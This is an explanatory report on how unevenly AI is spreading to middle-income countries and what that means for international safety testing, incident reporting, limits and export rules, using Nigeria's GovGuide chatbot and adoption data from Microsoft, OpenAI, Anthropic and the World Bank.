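# How uneven AI diffusion across countries affects global safety coordination

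## What do AI diffusion and safety coordination mean?

AI diffusion is the spread of artificial intelligence from where companies develop it into regular use elsewhere. Safety coordination is joint action by states to reduce AI risks that cross borders, for example through common tests, incident reports, agreed limits and treaties. Diffusion affects coordination because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most capable models, while people use AI in nearly every country. Most governments therefore have to manage the risks of a technology they did not make, and many have few people who can examine it.

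A chatbot in Nigeria is a small example. In May 2026 the country's digital economy ministry, FMCIDE, launched GovGuide Nigeria, which answers questions about government services by voice or text in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A Nigerian company, Publica AI, built it on Llama, the American company Meta's family of language models. The ministry presented the project as a partnership with Meta rather than a purchase. GovGuide draws on material from more than 35 ministries and over 60 agencies, according to *Two audiences, two tools*, a case study from Apolitical, a platform for public servants. The ministry has published no figures on GovGuide's users, its accuracy or its effect on services. GovGuide may still have been tested, and Nigeria may have people able to test it, but a Nigerian who asks it in Hausa how to replace a lost certificate has no public evidence of how often it answers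 such questions correctly.

Britain's government also runs its public chatbot on an American model, so importing the model is not the whole problem. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked some 26,000 questions. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The chatbot's team also counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" it, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and found that its safeguards had stopped them all. The New Zealand Government's *Lessons unlocked* similarly describes how officials compared seven language models for their own assistant. Both governments had staff who could run such tests, and both told the public about them.

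### Four things that spread separately

Two measurements describe how far a technology has spread. The adoption lag is the time between its first use anywhere and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how many people there use it, and how much, once it has arrived. A country can have a short lag and low intensity, for example if the technology arrives early but only a few people in the capital use it.

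It also matters which kind of AI use is spreading. Personal use needs little more than a phone, a connection and a free account, but it remains very uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates ranging from over half the population in some countries to probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Use by firms and governments needs budgets, usable records and staff who will change how they work, yet it can still come before widespread personal use. TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) reported a warning that poor rural broadband and low smartphone use may keep many Nigerians from using the chatbot, GovGuide, in which case the state will have adopted AI before many of its citizens.

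The ability to build models has spread least. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and most countries, rich or poor, have no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have some influence on AI policy but host no such developer. They include Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, as well as France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

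Evaluation capacity is a separate matter. It consists of the staff, computing power, data, access to models and legal standing needed to evaluate models. Britain has considerable evaluation capacity but no frontier developer of its own. Its AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models, and it checks frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. However, Schwab and colleagues point out that the institute has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies choose to submit. Nigeria shows that a country can have legal power without published testing. Its data protection regulator fined Meta $32.8 million, according to TechCabal, although later reports indicated that the regulator had waived the fine. For safety, the gap to watch is between how much a country uses AI and how well it can evaluate what it uses.

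### Models, systems and tests

A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus whatever a company adds to make it usable. In the Nigerian case, Llama is the model and GovGuide is the system. The difference matters legally because a duty on a model falls on its developer, while a duty on a system can apply to the organisation that deploys it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can translate, write software and answer questions, whereas a narrow system does one job. Lawmakers have tried to define the frontier by the amount of computation used in training. California's statute counts a model as frontier above 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵. A chatbot for government information does not need a model that large.

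A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The supplier can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it, and a repair reaches every customer at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines, which lets them keep sensitive data there and adapt the model to a low-resource language, one with little digital text for training and testing. But Bengio and colleagues stress that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model far more easily than from a hosted one, and that the developer can neither recall the copies nor make anyone install a fix. Meta calls its open-weight model Llama open source, but most specialists don't, because its licence restricts use and its release leaves out the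 training code.

Testing also comes in two forms. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An audit is an independent examination of one system, in or near use, with documented findings. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include an organisation's internal reviews.) An evaluator might measure whether Llama gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, and the result would be useful wherever the same version runs. An auditor would check whether GovGuide quotes the right passport fee, whether its Yoruba answers match its English ones, and who keeps users' questions. The British pilots do not fit neatly into either category because they examined a finished system, as an audit does, but were run by the team that built it.

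An evaluation done abroad cannot fully replace an audit at home. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose ten members include Kenya, has come close to acknowledging this. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members agree safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. They also agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but have not settled how. This creates a difficulty for any country whose AI consists largely of local systems built on foreign models.

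### What coordination asks of a state that builds no frontier models

Governments mean different things by AI safety. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, contrasts concern about rare catastrophes, such as humans losing control of advanced systems, with concern about harms that are already visible, such as discrimination, misinformation and breaches of privacy. Many governments of the Global South (developing countries, though sources differ on which ones to include) put the visible harms first. These governments have less reason to lend their few specialists to international work on catastrophes.

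Common tests are the most technically demanding form of coordination. States agree on how to measure a model so that other countries can interpret one institute's results. To take part as an equal, a state needs evaluation capacity, including test questions in its own languages. A state without it can practise regulatory reliance, which means using another authority's assessment to make its own decision. This is sensible if the foreign test covered the languages and uses that matter locally, but risky otherwise. Few states require anyone to test at all. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification that Schwab and colleagues found across their sample, six are binding law.

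Incident reporting requires administration more than science. A working duty to report needs a body to receive reports, a defined event that triggers them, a deadline, and a penalty for failing to report. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions, including Nigeria and South Africa, have no reporting duty of their own, and outside the European Union no binding rule now in force requires providers to report serious AI incidents. A country that only imports AI may still hold information that nobody else has, since a fault that appears only in Hausa will be found where people speak Hausa. Someone there has to recognise that the AI caused the harm and know whom to tell.

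Agreed limits, which campaigners call red lines, are bans on things too dangerous to permit. How well an importing state can enforce a limit depends on what it bans. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. An importing state can police a use, because the user is usually within its reach. A limit on capability works best before a model's release, when the model is still in a laboratory abroad. The importer can then only sign the agreement and perhaps refuse to let an offending model onto its market, which would require a test result it trusted.

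A supplier state sets export rules on its own, and they become coordination only where importers agree to the terms. The best-known example is the American Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, which uses "diffusion" to mean controlled shipments of chips and models, a narrower sense than their spread into regular use. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explained in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rules governed who could import advanced chips, how many they could import, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. Tom's Hardware reported in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* that unverified buyers in the middle tier of countries could import up to 50,000 AI processors per country, and that this limit doubled if their government reached a formal agreement with the United States.

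The framework did not last long as policy. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, but *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, noted in early 2026 that the department had not yet formally done so. *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that by March 2026 the government had withdrawn a draft of new rules and was preparing others. An importer can therefore spend money and political effort meeting conditions that the exporter later drops.

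A state that joins a treaty must ratify the text and bring its own law into line. Only one binding international treaty deals specifically with AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It contains nothing specific on loss of control or on help with weapons of mass destruction, so Schwab and colleagues conclude that the states in their sample that negotiated or signed it took on no duty directed at general-purpose models. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, none of them African. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls the overall international response to AI fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. For now, then, an importing state needs to make few legal commitments to take part in coordination, but it does need skilled people, who are scarce.

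### Which countries count as middle-income

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person and updates the list every July. The thresholds below, from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), apply until the end of June 2027. The examples come from *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the list kept by ACPE, an American accreditor of pharmacy degrees.

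| Income group | GNI per person in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Rwanda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, India |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | South Africa, Brazil, China |
| High | More than $14,375 | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman |

A middle-income country belongs to either of the World Bank's two middle income groups. The label describes average income and is a poor guide to anything else. Togo rose out of the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census lowered its population estimate, as the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) explains, and Jordan moved up after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. China is a middle-income country that builds frontier models, so claims about dependence on imported models do not automatically apply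 to it.

The six Gulf monarchies are high-income, which makes them a useful contrast to poor countries that adopt AI late. If a Gulf state with ample money also tests little of the AI it uses, then lack of money is not enough to explain limited testing elsewhere.

### A chain of four claims

The worry about uneven diffusion comes down to four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Middle-income countries adopt AI late. Adoption lags and figures on intensity of use can confirm or refute this, separately for individuals and for organisations.
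2. They import the models they use. To check this, one has to know who built the model under a local product, and who can change or withdraw it.
3. They do little testing of their own. Relevant evidence includes published evaluations and audits, the staff and powers of public bodies, and the languages that tests cover.
4. Global management of AI risk suffers as a result. This requires a causal route from weak testing in one country to greater danger, or weaker agreements, elsewhere.

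One of these claims can be true where another is false. Britain, for example, imports the model behind its chatbot but tests the chatbot at length. A country that adopted AI early and tested little would be a counterexample to the claim about lateness. It would also be more exposed than a late adopter, because more people would be relying on unchecked systems. The claim about global risk is the hardest to establish. A wrong answer from GovGuide about a Nigerian certificate harms a Nigerian, and the claim needs a further argument for why the South Korean or Canadian government should worry about it.

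## Are middle-income countries adopting AI late?

"Late" can mean a long adoption lag or low intensity of use. The distinction matters for safety because a country that AI has not reached has little to oversee, while one where a minority uses it already has people to protect and may have few engineers or officials who know the technology well enough to notice when it fails. Research on earlier technologies gives some reason to expect that AI will arrive early in most middle-income countries but be used little.

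### What earlier technologies suggest

Poor countries now have railways, electricity and mobile phones, but the income gap between rich and poor countries grew greatly over the past two centuries, which is puzzling if technology makes countries rich. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, examines this puzzle using records of 25 technologies in 132 countries. The paper fits a curve to the growth of each technology in each country. A long adoption lag shifts the curve to the right, so the same growth happens later. Low intensity of use shifts the curve down, so the country still has less of the technology many years after it arrived.

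Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries narrowed their delay in adopting new technologies relative to the West, but the gap in intensity of use grew. Steamships took around a century to reach the average country, while mobile phones and the internet took well under twenty years. Comin and Mestieri attribute a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century to adoption lags, and during the twentieth to differences in intensity of use.

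If AI follows the same course, it should reach middle-income countries quickly and then stay thinly used there for a long time. It has already arrived quickly. OpenAI put ChatGPT on a public website in November 2022, and people in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not have to wait years for a local launch. It is less certain that use will stay thin. Many of the technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied needed new local equipment, such as track, wires or tractors. A chatbot runs on data centres abroad and on phones that many people already own, which could let poor countries catch up faster than they did with electricity.

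In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that some states pulled ahead during the industrial revolutions because they spread a general-purpose technology, one that many sectors can use, through the whole economy. A common alternative explanation is that they invented the key technologies and dominated the new industries. Spreading a technology this widely took decades and required many engineers of ordinary skill. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the American schools and colleges that trained many mechanical engineers and so helped machine production spread from one industry to the next.

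On this view, a middle-income country can gain a great deal from AI it did not invent if enough of its people can adapt the technology for banks, clinics or factories. These people would also be the most likely recruits for testing AI systems, so a shortage of them would hold back both productive use and evaluation. However, Ding's cases are all great powers, so it is hard to know how far the argument applies to Kenya or Egypt, where good engineers may leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

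In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much the adopter must reorganise. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation, so very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it did not fit the way they worked. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz adds that military uses of AI will spread faster if they draw on commercial technology, because the civilian market then bears much of the cost.

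His argument extends to civilian AI. Personal use costs almost nothing and requires no reorganisation, so it should spread fastest. A ministry that wants to use AI to check benefit claims may pay little per query, but it has to digitise its records and change what its staff do, so it will probably adopt AI slowly even in a rich country. Training a frontier model costs so much that few organisations anywhere will try.

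### Whether the gap in personal use is widening

Microsoft publishes regular estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. The 2025 figures below come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the first-quarter 2026 figures come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures, which Microsoft released in September, come from a report by the Thai newswire InfoQuest (2026). The last column is the northern rate divided by the southern rate.

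| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening and reports that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the first quarter of 2026. That is right in percentage points, since the share of people using AI rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. But the North started from a higher base, so the relative growth rates were much closer, at about 11% in the North and 9% in the South. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 points that quarter, while the ratio of adoption in the North to adoption in the South rose only from 1.75 to 1.79.

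In the second quarter the gap grew again and the ratio fell slightly. Proportional growth was a little faster in the South, at about 5.2% against 4.7%, though rounding in the published rates could explain the whole difference. A writer can accurately cite the same data to show a widening divide, using the gap, or a stable one, using the ratio.

The gap in points can also mislead about the future. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again once most people who want them have them. If the South follows the same curve as the North a few years later, the gap will widen while the North is on the steep part and close afterward. If the South's curve levels off lower, the gap will last. Comin and Mestieri distinguish these two possibilities, a delay and a lower intensity of use, but four readings over little more than a year aren't enough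 to show which one applies.

A rough estimate puts the South about three years behind the North. In the second quarter of 2026, the South's rate was still 6.7 points below the North's rate for the first half of 2025. It had risen 0.8 points in the latest quarter, and at that pace it would need about two more years to reach that level. This straight-line projection is crude, and the delay would be shorter if growth in the South sped up. Three years would still be short compared with the lags that Comin and Mestieri recorded.

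The South has a lower rate than the North but more users. The world average of 18.8% is much closer to the southern rate than to the northern one, which implies that about four-fifths of the working-age population in Microsoft's calculation live in the South. About two-thirds of all users must then live there too. Safety tests that cover only the languages and habits of rich countries therefore reflect the circumstances of a minority of users.

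Microsoft's North and South do not correspond to income groups. According to InfoQuest, the North consists of wealthy industrial countries such as the United States, South Korea and Japan, and the South consists of developing countries across most of Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia. The South has four-fifths of the world's working-age people, so it must include both India and China. Its average therefore combines low-income countries with middle-income ones, and a country that builds frontier models with dozens that import them.

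### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft estimates generative AI use across each country's whole working-age population, including people who don't use Microsoft products. It aggregates and anonymises telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. It then adjusts for the share of devices and operating systems in each country that its data miss, and for internet access and population.

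The estimates depend more on the adjustment in some countries than in others. Microsoft directly observes much of the activity in countries where most people use Windows computers, but it has to infer most of it where people mainly go online with Android phones, as is common in Africa and South Asia. The estimates are therefore probably weakest in the places where the question of lateness matters most. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. An error in China's estimate would noticeably shift the average for the whole South.

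Some of the national AI adoption rates in Microsoft's table for 2025 are probably regional estimates that Microsoft assigned to every country in a region. Twelve West African countries have identical rates, 8.7% in the first half of the year and 9.3% in the second. They include Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger, which differ greatly in income and internet access. Eight countries in and around East Africa, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, share a different pair of rates. If these are regional estimates, 9.3% should not be cited as a measurement of adoption in Nigeria.

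The measure also counts a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as a person who uses it all day, so it doesn't show how much people use AI. Microsoft acknowledges that no single metric is perfect and plans to add others.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject too. Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026) reported that annual revenue from Azure, its cloud computing business, had passed $100 billion and that its Copilot assistant had over 30 million paid seats. High adoption figures help sell AI, and a finding that poor countries lack digital infrastructure helps a company that provides it. This is a good reason to compare the figures with other evidence, but it doesn't show they are wrong. Microsoft has also published the country dataset and a technical paper on its method, so outsiders can at least examine both.

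### Middle-income countries above and below the average

Middle-income countries stand on both sides of the world average, which was 16.3% in the second half of 2025. These are some of Microsoft's estimates for that period:

| Above the world average | Below the world average |
|---|---|
| Jordan, 27.0% | India, 15.7% |
| Vietnam, 23.5% | Egypt, 13.4% |
| Colombia, 22.0% | Indonesia, 12.7% |
| South Africa, 21.1% | Pakistan, 10.3% |
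| Malaysia, 19.7% | Nigeria, 9.3% (probably a regional estimate) |
| Brazil, 17.1% | Kenya, 8.1% |

Jordan was just behind the United States (28.3%). Vietnam, Colombia and South Africa were all ahead of two high-income countries, Japan and Greece (19.1% each), so calling South Africa a late adopter would mean saying the same of Japan. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported that South Africa rose to 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and ranked 46th of 147 economies.

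AI adoption is growing at different speeds in the countries below the average. Thailand rose from 9.1% in the first half of 2025 to 13.4% a year later. Kenya gained 0.3 percentage points between the two halves of 2025, the smallest rise of any country in the table above.

The Kenyan figure may be too low, because a survey found much higher use. DataReportal (2025), in the July update of its *Digital 2025* series, ranked Kenya first in the world for ChatGPT use, based on online surveys by the research firm GWI. Some 42% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over said they had used it in the past month. People who answer online surveys tend to be more urban, educated and at ease with technology than other internet users, so the true share is probably lower. But even if only a third of Kenyans were online, 42% of them would be 14% of the population, well above Microsoft's estimate. The two sources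 don't settle whether Kenya has many early, keen users whom a method based on computers largely misses, or a small connected group of keen users in a mostly offline population.

### What other usage data add

OpenAI's data suggest that poorer countries are catching up faster than Microsoft's data do. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), who include OpenAI staff and academic economists, compared ChatGPT's weekly users with each country's online population. They found disproportionate growth in low- and middle-income countries between May 2024 and May 2025. According to OpenAI's summary, growth in the lowest-income countries was more than four times that in the highest-income ones. Growth rates can look high in countries that start with very few users, and counting only people who are online leaves out lack of internet access, one of the main causes of the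 divide. The study does show that people in poorer countries who can get online have been quick to take up ChatGPT.

Anthropic's data suggest a much wider gap between countries. Its September 2025 *Economic Index* report divided each country's share of the use of Claude, the company's AI model, by that country's share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. In Microsoft's data for late 2025, the share of people who use AI was only about four times as high in Singapore as in India.

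Part of the difference comes from the product. Claude attracts programmers and other professionals more than casual users, and many Indians who use AI probably use a different chatbot. Microsoft also counts how many people use AI, while Anthropic's index reflects how much they use Claude. If people in rich countries are both more likely to use AI and heavier users of it, as one would expect from Comin and Mestieri's work, a count of users will understate the gap in intensity. Anthropic also found that coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with roughly a third worldwide, which suggests that a skilled minority accounts for much of the activity there.

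*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* by Liu, Huang and Wang, a background paper for the World Bank's latest flagship report, uses web traffic data that come from neither company. It estimates that around 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in 2025, compared with under 6% in upper-middle-income countries, under 5% in lower-middle-income countries and under 1% in low-income countries. The drop from high-income to middle-income countries is far steeper than in Microsoft's figures, partly because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, the largest upper-middle-income country. Even allowing for this, the estimates give little support to the idea that middle-income countries have caught up in personal use.

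### Firms and governments

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* contains two findings about firms that seem to conflict. AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged and now matches the rate in the United States. Yet developing countries still lag in adopting AI, and having fewer jobs with tasks that AI can do explains only part of the lag.

The two findings are compatible, given the comparison country and the kind of use. The United States is an unusual comparison because it leads in building models but ranked only 21st in personal use in early 2026. A firm in Bogotá can match an American firm's AI use just by having staff summarise documents or draft emails with a chatbot. The World Bank found wider gaps in more complex uses, and between small and large firms. Firms that already had complementary digital tools adopted AI faster. Productivity, access to markets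 and a habit of innovation also predicted adoption and more sophisticated use.

This fits Ding's argument fairly well. Chatbot subscriptions spread easily, but changing how a firm works requires skills and management that many firms lack. National averages also hide differences within countries. A large exporter in South Africa may have more in common with a German firm than with a small shop in its own city. Surveys of firms often leave out unregistered businesses, which employ a large share of workers in India and Nigeria, so the matching rates may describe the better-organised part of each economy.

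Governments use AI differently from their citizens. The World Bank found that governments in lower-income countries mostly use it for decision support, early warnings, and analysing satellite images and other geographic data. They rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things from existing records, rather than on generative AI, so a chatbot like Nigeria's GovGuide is unusual. Microsoft's figures cover only generative products and therefore miss most of the AI that these governments use. A country could rank near the bottom of Microsoft's list even if its government uses a model to select which taxpayers to audit.

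Middle-income countries are also not the only ones whose governments have been slow to adopt AI. The World Bank found that computerised management systems were widespread in governments at every income level, but AI was not. This is what we would expect from Horowitz's emphasis on reorganisation, because ministries everywhere find it hard to change established work. One difference by income is relevant to safety. Low- and lower-middle-income governments rarely have official guidelines or licences for generative AI, so civil servants there who use a chatbot at work probably do so through personal accounts, where their employer can't see what they enter or how they use the answers.

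### What slows adoption

Differences in electricity and internet access explain part of the gap in AI use. Microsoft estimates that 98.1% of people in the North have electricity and 90.1% use the internet, compared with 88.9% and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI. This lowers the ratio between North and South from 1.79 to 1.3, removing more than half of the proportional gap. Dividing by electricity access instead lowers the ratio only to about 1.6.

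Microsoft uses internet access as an input when it estimates AI use, so a country with few internet users will tend to have a low AI figure partly because of the method. The true influence of internet access may be somewhat smaller or larger than these ratios suggest, though people do need a connection to use a hosted model.

Middle-income countries also differ too much for one physical explanation to cover them all. Brazil, Jordan and Vietnam have near-universal electricity. In Nigeria, roughly four people in ten have no electricity, and many of the others have frequent power cuts. The type of phone also matters. The World Bank points out that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and most chatbots are designed for smartphones.

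Price affects how much people use AI more than when it reaches them. Free versions let people start, but heavy users soon reach the usage limits. American chatbots commonly charge $20 a month for a subscription, or $240 a year. That is about 5% of average income at the top of the World Bank's lower-middle-income group and about 20% at the bottom. Microsoft attributes the spread of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, partly to its lack of a subscription fee, and estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Firms told the World Bank that their main reasons for not adopting AI were lack of knowledge and high costs.

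Language is a plausible cause, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption where low-resource languages dominate, after adjusting for income and internet access, and gave Malawi and Laos as examples. But in Microsoft's table for 2025, Malawi's rates are identical to those of Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. If Microsoft assigned a regional estimate to all four, Malawi's rates are not evidence about the effect of its languages. Laos has a distinct rate, which is low but rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, one of the fastest increases anywhere.

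South Korea gives better evidence that quality in a language matters. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model available for free, scored 16 on a Korean university entrance exam, while its successors GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 75 and 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft also mentions new government policies and a craze for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and its data can't separate the three causes. Korean also has far more digital text than Hausa or Lao, so the Korean case shows what happened after models became good at one language but doesn't show how soon they will become good at languages with less text.

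Using a chatbot requires basic digital skills, which Microsoft puts at 70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South. Adapting AI for an organisation takes scarcer skills in preparing data, connecting the model to existing software and judging whether the output is good enough. The World Bank blog post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions to the constraints. Where these are weak, a country can train many programmers and still have few organisations able to use them well.

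Tight public budgets slow adoption by governments in particular. The World Bank reports that officials named skills and connectivity as the main obstacles in front-line services, and data as the main obstacle in back offices. All three cost money before any AI runs. A grant can pay for a pilot, but a hosted model brings regular bills, often in dollars, and someone has to maintain the records it uses. The World Bank therefore advises governments to fund AI as a continuing operation, which a finance ministry with heavy debts may find harder than paying for a launch.

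### Where "late" is accurate

For personal use, generative AI reached most middle-income countries almost as soon as it reached rich ones. Use is lower in India, Indonesia and Egypt than in most rich countries, but higher in Jordan, Vietnam and South Africa than in several rich countries. Middle-income and rich countries probably differ more in how heavily people use AI than in how many people use it, although the best evidence for this comes from a single company's product.

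Firms in developing countries have adopted basic AI tools quickly but are behind in uses that require them to reorganise. Governments at most income levels are slow to adopt AI, so a ministry in a middle-income country that doesn't use it may be quite typical.

Middle-income countries are not "late" to building frontier models, since most rich countries do not build them either. The word also implies that every country will eventually build them, whereas the World Bank argues that most developing countries can benefit by adopting and adapting existing AI. It found that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. The skills needed to adapt models may therefore be much more widespread than the money needed to build them.

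Adoption figures count people who use AI, not people who can test it, so they can't show whether a country is late to develop evaluation capacity. The United Arab Emirates, for example, leads Microsoft's ranking at 73.3%, but that figure doesn't measure how well anyone there tests the systems in use.

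## Whose AI do they import, and who controls it once it is in use?

Middle-income countries import much of their general-purpose AI, mostly from American and Chinese companies. A government's control over this AI depends heavily on how it is supplied. A supplier can repair or withdraw a model it hosts, whereas a ministry that downloads an open-weight model keeps its copy and has to maintain it.

### Four ways to import a model

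Besides hosted models and open-weight models, countries import finished applications and full packages. A finished application, such as banking software or a symptom checker, contains another company's model, and the buyer may not know which one. A full package, which American officials call a "full stack", combines the data centre, chips, cloud services and models in one purchase. The table shows who usually controls each type of import, though contracts can change the details.

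| Who can... | Hosted model | Open-weight model run locally | Finished application | Full package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| update it? | The supplier, for all customers at once | Whoever runs the copy; the developer can only offer a new version | The vendor, and the company that supplies its model | The operator of the data centre; the model's supplier too, if the model is hosted |
| watch for misuse? | The supplier; customers see only their own users | Whoever runs the copy | The vendor, and perhaps the model's supplier | The operator, and perhaps the model's supplier |
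| restrict it? | The supplier and its government; customers can add limits of their own | Whoever runs the copy; the developer's licence terms are hard to enforce | The vendor, the model's supplier and their governments | The operator, the suppliers and the exporting government |
| cut it off? | The supplier or its government, within hours | Nobody abroad, once the copy is on local machines | The vendor; the model's supplier too, if the model is hosted | Any supplier whose part the buyer can't replace |
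| test it? | Anyone with an account can test its answers; deeper tests need the supplier's help | Anyone with enough chips and skill | The buyer can test the product, but often not the model inside | The buyer, as far as the contract allows |

### One health service, imported four ways

Suppose a health ministry sets up a service that answers parents' questions about fevers, vaccines and medicines by text message. A few months later, a nurse notices that, in one local language, the service recommends the adult dose of a malaria drug for small children.

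If the service uses a hosted model, the ministry's engineers can add a filter the same day that sends every question about doses to a nurse. Only the supplier can correct the model itself, and it may take a long time to address a fault in one small language. The supplier may also replace the model with a newer version that gets the dose right but makes a different mistake. The ministry therefore needs to repeat its tests whenever the model changes. Without tests, it may not learn of the new mistake until another nurse reports it.

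With an open-weight model, the ministry can retrain its copy on correct answers in the local language and keep parents' questions on its own computers. It can also stay with one version for years, which is valuable in a medical service because the answers that doctors have checked will not change. But nobody abroad will look for the fault, and nobody will repair it if the two engineers who understand the system leave for better jobs.

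A ministry that bought a finished symptom checker would report a fault to the vendor. If the vendor rents its model from another company, the complaint may have to pass through both companies. The ministry may also be unable to use a foreign institute's evaluation because it doesn't know which model the product uses. A good contract would name the model, require a warning before any change and permit outside tests.

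When a country imports a full AI package, its health service might share a data centre with the tax office and the land registry. If the health service's AI system gives a wrong dose, who corrects it depends on the contract and on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. The ministry has most of its bargaining power before it signs, because replacing the package later would disrupt every office that uses it.

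The four arrangements would also fare differently if the supplier's government ordered a halt. The hosted service would stop at once unless the ministry had a second model ready, and the symptom checker would stop too if its vendor relied on the same model. The downloaded copy would keep running. The data centre would keep its chips, but it could lose a hosted model and struggle to buy more equipment.

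### Who supplies what in 2026

American companies supply many of the leading hosted models, and the US government now promotes American AI abroad. President Trump ordered an export programme in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to the law firm Steptoe. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout. Companies still submitted 78 applications, as the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported in July.

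In November the department chose 33 consortia for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Each had to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American commercial diplomats will show foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages. The chosen consortia also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 consortia, and selection brings government support rather than a contract (IANS, 2026, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*). It is therefore too early to say how many packages middle-income countries will buy.

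The programme has a political aim as well as a commercial one. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, said in a statement from the International Trade Administration that it would help build the world's AI infrastructure on American technology, standards and values. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it will mostly serve buyers who can already pay and do little for a country like Kenya or Pakistan.

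The Commerce Department also restricts exports. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule that limits sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes. The rule, reported in the same week as the 33 consortia, also requires licences for five more countries. Such rules matter even to a ministry that uses a Chinese open-weight model, because it may want to run the model on American chips.

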